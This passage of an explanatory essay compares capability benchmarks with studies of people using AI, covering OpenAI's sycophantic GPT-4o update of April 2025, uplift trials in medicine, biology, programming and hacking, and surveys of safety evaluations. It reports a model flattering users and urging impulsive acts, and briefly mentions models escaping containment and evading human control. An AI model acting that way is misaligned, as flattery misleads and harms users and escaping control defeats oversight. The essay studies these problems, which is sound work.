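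Some researchers worry about both present harms and catastrophe. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, describe how AI could cause failures in social and political institutions. They call these risks complementary to concerns about loss of control, which Yoshua Bengio and Russell are both known for raising.

Another argument is that many harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, don't require advanced capabilities, so a developer that waited for a capability threshold before investigating them would never start. Such harms can also take a long time to prove. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the link between social media and eating disorders among teenagers, which people suspected long before there was evidence.

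### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A harm of this kind got past OpenAI's tests in 2025. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

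The cause lay in training. During reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, and in a simplified version with two of them it is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂,

where r₁ is the main signal, r₂ is a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. The new user-feedback signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

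Each of the changes had looked beneficial individually. Leveson would recognise the pattern, although here the parts interacted inside the training process, so a good test of the finished model could have caught the result. OpenAI ran several kinds of check before launch:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
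| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

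OpenAI's managers had favourable numbers and launched the model despite the experts' unease. They monitored early use and user feedback over the following weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The episode supports the critics in one respect, because even perfect evaluations of dangerous capabilities could have missed the problem. GPT-4o had always been able to flatter people. The update made it more likely to do so, and the way people used the product made that change serious. OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many people now came to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year before. Leveson's point that systems change over time applies here, since OpenAI's tests had not kept up with this shift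 in use.

The episode also complicates their argument, because including people in an evaluation helps only if the evaluator measures the right thing about them. The user trial evaluated people using the model, yet its result was misleading. People enjoy flattery, so a study that measures whether users are pleased will count it as an improvement. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A cheap automated test of whether the model agreed with false or reckless statements might have done better than the user trial.

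OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Its main safety tests could already block a launch, but it had mostly used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception to track progress. The company promised to treat faults in behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch too, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.

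This account comes from OpenAI and gives no estimate of how many users the update harmed. The quick recovery also depended on the company's control of the model, which it would have lost if it had published the weights.

### Who should choose what to test

OpenAI employees decided, on behalf of hundreds of millions of people, how to weigh thumbs-up ratings against experts' concerns. Any evaluator who chooses a harm, a measure and an acceptable limit makes similar judgements. Weidinger and colleagues argue that limits are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that centres the people the system may affect.

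The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a related case in their 2023 *Science* article, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for work that places AI's risks within the wider social systems it belongs to. At a workshop described by the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar said that setting goals such as "safety" takes both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

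Wider participation is fairer, and it might also produce better measurements. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, recommend that scientists involve people with direct experience of a system in designing evaluations, collecting data and interpreting the results. A family that had been through the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, might have told an evaluator to count the months it took to correct an error. But participation takes people's time, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that for some communities, inclusion in an evaluation can amount to surveillance.

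This argument addresses who chooses the tests but not which tests they should choose. A pandemic could harm anyone, so a representative public might well ask for more testing of models' biological abilities. Testing a model alone can also reveal value judgements. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to a language model and compared the spread of its answers with those of people in different countries. The model's answers about whether it would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. This comparison doesn't establish whose values a model's answers should resemble.

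### Replies from the capability side

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that a person is using the model for some purpose, so it has less force when a model acts by itself. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety from traditional "downstream" safety. Engineers assess downstream safety in a particular setting, such as a road with a speed limit. Upstream safety covers matters that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A model with that ability could be dangerous in an accounting firm or a school, and evaluators would want to know about it before anyone had chosen an application.

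Context still matters when a model acts autonomously. The models that attacked Hugging Face got out through weaknesses in the environment that was supposed to contain them, and what such a model can do next depends on its network access, its passwords and whether anybody is watching. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies one of Leveson's methods to this problem. One hazard it lists is a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its actual capabilities or autonomy. It requires safeguards to match or exceed those capabilities at all times, and if they fall short, somebody must strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. Nobody can check that requirement without measuring the capabilities. Since a test gives only a lower bound on capabilities, safeguards that exactly match the measured level may already be too weak.

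Another reply concerns scale. A developer with a billion users can't choose its context, because nearly every context will occur. If q is the share of users who have both the wish and the means to do great harm with a certain ability, then among N users the expected number of such people is

N × q.

If q is 1 in 100 million, a billion users would include ten such people. If the ability is dangerous enough, ten is too many, even if a study shows that typical users behave well. Leveson's own approach supports this, since she defines a hazard as a state that leads to loss under worst-case conditions.

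The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, a laboratory, and the skill to grow and spread a pathogen. If those obstacles bring q down to 1 in 100 billion, the expected number among a billion users falls to 0.01. A capability test can't measure q, but it can show when q needs urgent study. Cullen (2024) replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that work on models is not useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

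The most practical objection to testing everything in context is that it doesn't specify what to test first. Even studying 20 uses of a model among 10 groups of people in each of 5 countries would require 1,000 studies, and a new model might arrive before the first dozen were complete. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluation is always incomplete, and suggest that developers imagine likely applications, map the steps a user would take in each, and begin with the high-risk ones.

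System safety engineers first ask the people with a stake in a system which losses they consider unacceptable. They then identify the states that could lead to those losses, work out how each state might come about, and finally decide what to change. People who build threat models for dangerous capability evaluations work in much the same way, from a feared outcome back to the obstacle that AI might remove. But Leveson puts little emphasis on probabilities, so her method provides no way to divide a budget between a likely small loss and an unlikely enormous one.

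It also works best when the engineers know what the system is for. A hospital introducing an AI tool can list its patients, staff and procedures. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list when training ends. The developer can test for a few abilities that would be dangerous in many settings, and study particular uses as it learns what they are.

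## Does a capability score predict what happens when people use the model?

Weidinger and colleagues treat a capability score as a proxy for effects on people. Researchers can check how good the proxy is by giving the same task to a model alone, to people with the model's help, and to people without it, then comparing the results. Since 2024, several teams have run trials like this in medicine, biology, hacking and programming. In most of them, the models helped people much less than one would expect from their test scores.

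### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

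When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. Odds are p/(1 − p), so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

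The transcripts show where the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. Many users who did receive a correct suggestion then failed to include it in their answer:

share with a correct answer ≈ 0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34.

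The 0.50 is roughly the share of users who reported a relevant condition after the model had mentioned one, assuming nobody thought of one independently. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were right. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than the models' lists. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

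*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a ready-made case and what a patient actually says. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions. In a classic study the paper cites, doctors reached their final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. A benchmark that supplies all the relevant facts doesn't test whether a model would ask for them.

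Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people's success rate was below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, were little better as predictors. When they chose the right course of action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only 2 or 3 points more often. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. These results are a reason for caution about benchmarks with simulated users, such as ImpactBench, although the simulators have improved since 2024.

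The participants acted out a scenario for £2.25, and someone with a real, frightening headache might try harder or think less clearly. The study also used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that ability to do laboratory work successfully. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

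The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had equipment and safety training, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Half could use the internet without AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

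The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did somewhat better on finer measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

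Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. As the weeks passed, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What the null result excludes

This trial does not settle whether models help novices in the laboratory. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the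 interval, so the trial did not rule out a relative benefit as large as either group expected.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The rule of thumb for sample size from the persuasion experiments also works for outcomes that are either success or failure:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average success rate across the two groups and d is the difference between them. With the rates the researchers assumed, this gives about 71 people per group, close to the number they recruited. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 330 per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

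The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. If four of 77 people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, but not 27%. Most novices with mid-2025 models and eight weeks of laboratory time would have failed, even with the materials and equipment supplied. That matters for biosecurity regardless of the ratio.

The pooled estimate also makes very large effects unlikely. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The pooled range ends well below fivefold, so this trial is evidence against an effect that large, at least for those models, but not against a twofold one.

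### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models of nearly the same age. Their participants were also biology novices, but did all their work on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

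Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts working without AI scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

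Even so, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. On one long virology task, models made no significant difference, possibly because the researchers had given everyone the key research paper, which left less for a model to add.

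The study's main weakness is that its results for the written questions come from only ten people. Participants also knew when they had access to a model, and a few found some of the questions online. But the estimated effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

### Experienced programmers

Experienced workers might handle a model's mistakes better than novices. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with such workers. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

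The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Using AI increased the time the programmers took to complete tasks by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. The programmers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

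Models of the time did well on programming benchmarks, and in an earlier experiment programmers had built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. But that task was small, self-contained and similar to many examples in the models' training data. The projects in the METR trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and a programmer with five years' experience on a project needed less help. Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other settings or to later models.

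METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI seemed to reduce how long tasks took. The estimated change was −18% (from −38% to +9%) for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and −4% (from −15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones, though both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these numbers unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, partly because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 22%, but if the programmer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving would be only 5%.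 METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

A survey of how much AI helps people doesn't need a comparison group, but the first trial showed how unreliable people's answers can be. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier result.

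### Why the trials disagree

Hong et al. and Zhang et al. tested similar people with similar models on the same general subject, so the age of the models can't explain why one effect was so much larger. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. One reason could be that physical work depends on tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, someone with perfect instructions for keeping cells free of contamination can still contaminate them for lack of practice.

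But a later study of the transcripts suggests that poor practical skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the study, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting work at the bench. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Their notebooks showed that many had also asked for extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a 41% success rate for the practical work, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as having had a chance to succeed.

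The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done had they chosen correctly, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the models often gave wrong advice at a step that needed no manual skill. A capability test of that step, using the vague questions that beginners ask, could have revealed the weakness without a laboratory.

Users' ability to ask good questions and judge the answers mattered in the other studies too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot what had gone wrong. Practice alone may not be enough, since people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models did better, but deferring would not have helped Bean's participants much, because their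 models offered several conditions at once, most of them wrong.

The format of the task also affects how large the benefit looks. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that many people can pick the capital of Laos from a list of four cities but could not name it unprompted. Batalis also argues that finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence of being able to help someone whose experiment has failed. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark questions as their outcome, so a participant could do well just by copying a correct answer from the model. In the laboratory, participants still had most of the work to do after getting a correct answer, and the programmers had to produce code that other people would accept into a demanding project.

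### The case that scores overstate effects

These trials give good reason to doubt that a high score means a large benefit to users. Bean's result gives particular reason for doubt, because people who used models named fewer relevant conditions than people who didn't. A test of the model alone has no comparison group, so it could not have shown that users would have been better off with a search engine.

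A trial of hacking found a similar gap. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience, but the estimates of success were generally not statistically significant. The models helped novices most at the start, which may have given them the basic skills or the motivation to continue. The models also refused requests from half of the people using them, so the result partly reflects the models'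 safeguards.

However, the trials do not show that scores always overstate effects. The laboratory and hacking trials were too imprecise to exclude a useful benefit, and Zhang and colleagues found a large one. In the medical and computer-based biology studies, people with a model usually did worse than the model alone on the same task. The model's score was therefore a rough upper limit on what its users achieved, although Humanity's Last Exam shows that people can sometimes exceed it.

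If that pattern holds, a low score is still reassuring, because users are unlikely to get much help from a model that can't do the task. When a model scores high, users might benefit as much as its ability allows, get no benefit, or even be harmed. Studies with people are therefore most valuable for tasks on which models already score well, such as medical advice and much of biology. But developers need the scores to identify those tasks, so the gap between scores and user outcomes does not show that studies with people should be run before capability tests.

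### The case that the gap is temporary

Supporters of capability evaluations can accept all these results and still argue that scores give early warning. On this view, a new ability appears first in tests of the model and affects people later, once models become more reliable and users learn how to work with them.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in the laboratory, and handled badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. But they tested the models on material from an old trial, and nobody used the improved answers in a laboratory. Their study therefore doesn't show whether participants with better advice would have succeeded or failed at the next step.

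METR's two trials come closest to a repeated measurement. The ten programmers who took part in both went from an apparent slowdown to an apparent speed-up in less than a year. The two confidence intervals overlap only between +2% and +9%, which suggests a real change. However, the first estimate includes six programmers who did not return, and the second comes from a trial that METR itself distrusts.

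A warning is also much more useful if people know how far ahead it comes. In virology, models beat experts on a benchmark in early 2025, but in a trial that summer they still gave novices little help in the lab. The delay between high scores and practical help was more than a few months, but the trial sets no upper limit. In programming, the delay may have been under a year. For medical advice, there is no repeat of Bean's experiment to estimate it from, and it could be indefinite if better models still depend on patients who don't know what to mention. Benchmarks that models have already saturated also can't show how soon results in practice will change.

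The gap can also close without users improving, because a model may become able to do the whole task alone. Aguirre and colleagues measured how much models helped people to hack, but Claude Mythos Preview later completed AISI's simulated network takeover by itself in some attempts. With a model like that, a novice's limits matter much less, and the model's own score is closer to a measure of what an attacker could achieve. This is not yet true of tasks that a person must do by hand, and it can't be true of medical advice, because the patient has to describe the symptoms and decide what to do.

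Researchers do not appear to have published a large trial of this kind with the models of late 2026. They could test the early-warning view's prediction by repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more participants. A clear benefit to novices would support that prediction. If the effect were small again, but this time measured precisely, it would suggest that something other than model quality is holding novices back.

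### How quickly studies with people age

The lack of current trials is partly a matter of timing:

| Subject of trial | Data collected | Results published | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | August–October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Programming (first trial) | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Laboratory biology | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
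| Hacking | September 2025–January 2026 | May 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |

The medical study was published 16 months after its participants used the models. Faster publication would help, as the first programming trial shows, but models also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 after six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the result reflects a mixture of models.

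Comparison groups also become harder to find over time. METR lost participants because they had come to depend on AI, and this will probably happen in other occupations. Once most people in a job use models every day, researchers may struggle to find anyone who is willing to work without them or who still works normally without them. Some of the most useful trials may be possible only before a technology becomes popular.

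In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, says he doesn't think money is the main obstacle to running such trials. This one cost $1.9 million, and he estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and few teams have the experience to run one. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

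Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers would still run on every new model. Each trial would show how much a given score meant for real users. Testing several models in one trial would add little to the cost, because most of the money goes to setting up the laboratory and recruiting people. Trials with experts would be harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

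The proposal works only if the developer can still strengthen the safeguards after a trial finds that the model helps novices more than the developer thought. Righetti accepts that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the release is reversible. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights would need the trial's result before doing so.

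## Where do research effort and legal duties go today?

Researchers publish far more tests of models alone than studies with people. In October 2023, Weidinger and Isaac reported a count of safety evaluations of generative AI. Of these, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched academic databases and the websites of AI policy organisations, read the documents that developers had released with well-known models, followed citations, and invited other researchers to submit evaluations. Their review covers more than 200 evaluations published in English from January 2018 to December 15, 2023. The 5.3% that assess systemic impact therefore amount to only a little over ten studies.

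The 85.6% includes tests for social harms as well as tests for skills like hacking or weapon-making, because the capability layer covers both. In the review, 95 evaluations concern representation and toxicity harms. Malicious use, human autonomy and socioeconomic harms had the thinnest coverage. In 2023, people worried about either bioweapons or emotional dependence could fairly complain that researchers were neglecting their subject.

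Even the best-covered area was covered narrowly. Of the 95 evaluations, 23% measured bias by looking at which jobs a model links with men or women, and six looked at hardly anything else. Rauh and colleagues trace this partly to the reuse of two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, which researchers built to test whether software could work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers then adopted them as general tests of bias in large models, and designers of new tests for image generators copied the idea. These tests do not measure bias by religion, age or disability.

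Rauh and colleagues suggest several reasons why capability tests dominate. Developers had published many of them when announcing new models. Outsiders could question a model through its public interface but could not inspect its training data or filters. AI researchers also know automated benchmarks best, while interviews, field observation and economic assessments come from other disciplines. Those methods already exist, so closing the gap depends more on hiring and funding people who can use them than on inventing new ones.

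### What developers report about social impact

Reuel and colleagues looked more closely at the social subjects that evaluators can test without involving users. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models, along with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored how much detail each source gave on each of seven subjects, from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the source reported no evaluation, a 1 that it mentioned the subject vaguely, a 2 that it gave a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 that readers could understand how the evaluators reached the result.

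| Subject | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |

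Each third-party result concerns one model, so a study that tested ten models adds ten.

On average, developers scored 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of that difference comes from the way the researchers built the comparison. A developer's report received a 0 for every subject it left out, whereas a third-party study was in the data only because it had evaluated something. About two-thirds of the scores for release reports were zeros. Companies averaged 0.56 in these reports, so when they did report something, they scored roughly

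0.56 / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 1.7.

That is still worse than the third parties, but it suggests that the main problem is silence.

Developers also used to report more. Their average score for environmental impact was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Across all seven subjects, the average fell from 1.25 to 0.28 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next. These averages fluctuate because they come from few models, only four in the 2022 quarter and eleven in the last one, and the mix of developers changes, so comparing the same company's reports over time is more reliable. Meta described its bias evaluations well for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

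To find out why, they interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another thought companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Toxic output gets more attention because it can embarrass a company directly, which makes it a familiar business risk.

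Some gaps are more excusable because the information is hard to get. Researchers lack reliable methods for measuring privacy risks or the treatment of data workers. Emissions depend on the local electricity supply, which is hard to identify when an operator won't reveal where its data centre is. But difficulty can't be the main reason for the decline in environmental reporting, because developers had managed it before. The other motives fit the pattern in the reports, but we can't tell from ten anonymous interviews how common those motives are.

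Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society, so their scores can't be used to judge whether developers run enough user studies. They also left out reports by groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which deal with subjects like biosecurity. Their study therefore doesn't show that dangerous capability evaluations have displaced social ones. It does show that developers have cut back on reporting social tests that need no participants, so the cost of recruiting people can't fully explain the decline.

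### What a count can prove

A small share suggests neglect, but it doesn't measure effort. In the DeepMind count, there were about six capability evaluations for every evaluation at the other two layers:

85.6 / (9.1 + 5.3) ≈ 5.9.

If a study of people or society costs 5.9 times as much as a capability test on average, researchers were spending equal amounts on both. A user study could plausibly cost that much more than a simple set of questions. The ratio is less plausible for the most elaborate benchmarks, since one of the biology benchmarks in Righetti's comparison cost more than the laboratory trial. Nobody has published the costs of all the evaluations in the review, so we can't tell from the count how researchers divided their money.

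The review also ended only 13 months after ChatGPT's release. Most employers had not yet adopted the technology, so economists could hardly have measured its effects. The persuasion experiments, the payroll study and the laboratory trial all came later. Developers and institutes have also produced many more capability tests since then, so the share of studies involving people could have risen or fallen.

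Some relevant research may be missing because its authors do not call it AI evaluation. A sociologist who interviews nurses about a new hospital system might publish the results as a study of nursing. Rauh and colleagues searched for terms such as "social impact" and "human-computer interaction", which would have caught some of this work. But they missed anything in other languages, and they excluded methods not yet applied to generative AI.

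The complete absence of evaluations is more informative than a low percentage. Rauh and colleagues found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video, although AI systems could already produce convincing speech. A safety team that wanted to check whether a voice generator worked worse for some dialects had no ready-made test. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party results on the treatment of data workers, because outsiders rarely learn how many people a developer employs for this work or where.

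Counting evaluations does not establish what share each kind should have. Evaluators need to repeat capability tests on every new model, while a good study of how students learn with chatbots may remain useful for several generations of models, so even a well-balanced programme would probably contain more capability tests than user studies.

### Incentives and grants

Publicity may also influence which evaluations researchers run. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the current environment favours dramatic findings about capabilities. Journalists and social media users share the news that a model can do something frightening. The developer also benefits, because evidence that a model could help a hacker is evidence that it is good with computers. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing who gets early access and which results go into a system card.

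Leicht thinks evaluators get little reward for carefully measuring a model's propensities, because the headline "AI model could deceive its developer" works almost as well whether the model does so 1% or 50% of the time. He worries that propensity research and narrower studies of particular routes to harm are neglected as a result.

Leicht offers no figures on what evaluators spend, so his argument is about incentives, not their measured effects. It does fit the interviews by Reuel and colleagues. A company can advertise a frightening capability, but it can hardly advertise a finding that its model is biased or wastes energy. The argument applies less clearly to studies of users, because newspapers readily report that a chatbot has harmed children, even if its developer would prefer them not to.

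Leicht supports evaluations and wants governments to be able to rely on them. For misuse, he wants evaluators to explain more directly how much harm a model's help would add, which uplift studies can help estimate. He also thinks the field's funding makes it politically vulnerable, because some funders pay for both testing organisations and policy groups that campaign to make testing mandatory, so opponents can allege a conflict of interest.

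Open Philanthropy's two calls for proposals in 2023 allow a rare comparison of actual grants. It awarded $25 million under a call for benchmarks of AI agents and $2 million under a companion call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. The benchmark call excluded randomised trials of AI's effects on workers, while the companion call invited them, along with public surveys, interviews with companies, collections of real cases, and forecasts.

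The funder had reasons to prefer tests that could reveal catastrophic risks early, and it asked applicants to use the benchmark call if their idea suited it. It expected proposals for the smaller call to vary more in how well they served its aims, and warned that it was more likely to reject them. A presentation for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, labelled that call "Everything else". It is hard to tell how much of the 12.5-fold difference reflects the funder's priorities rather than a lack of applicants without knowing how many good proposals each call received.

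The gap in funding for studies with people could be even larger than it appears from the totals. The only grant the funder names from the $2 million went to a panel of experts forecasting AI's capabilities and economic impacts, which is useful research but doesn't observe anyone using AI.

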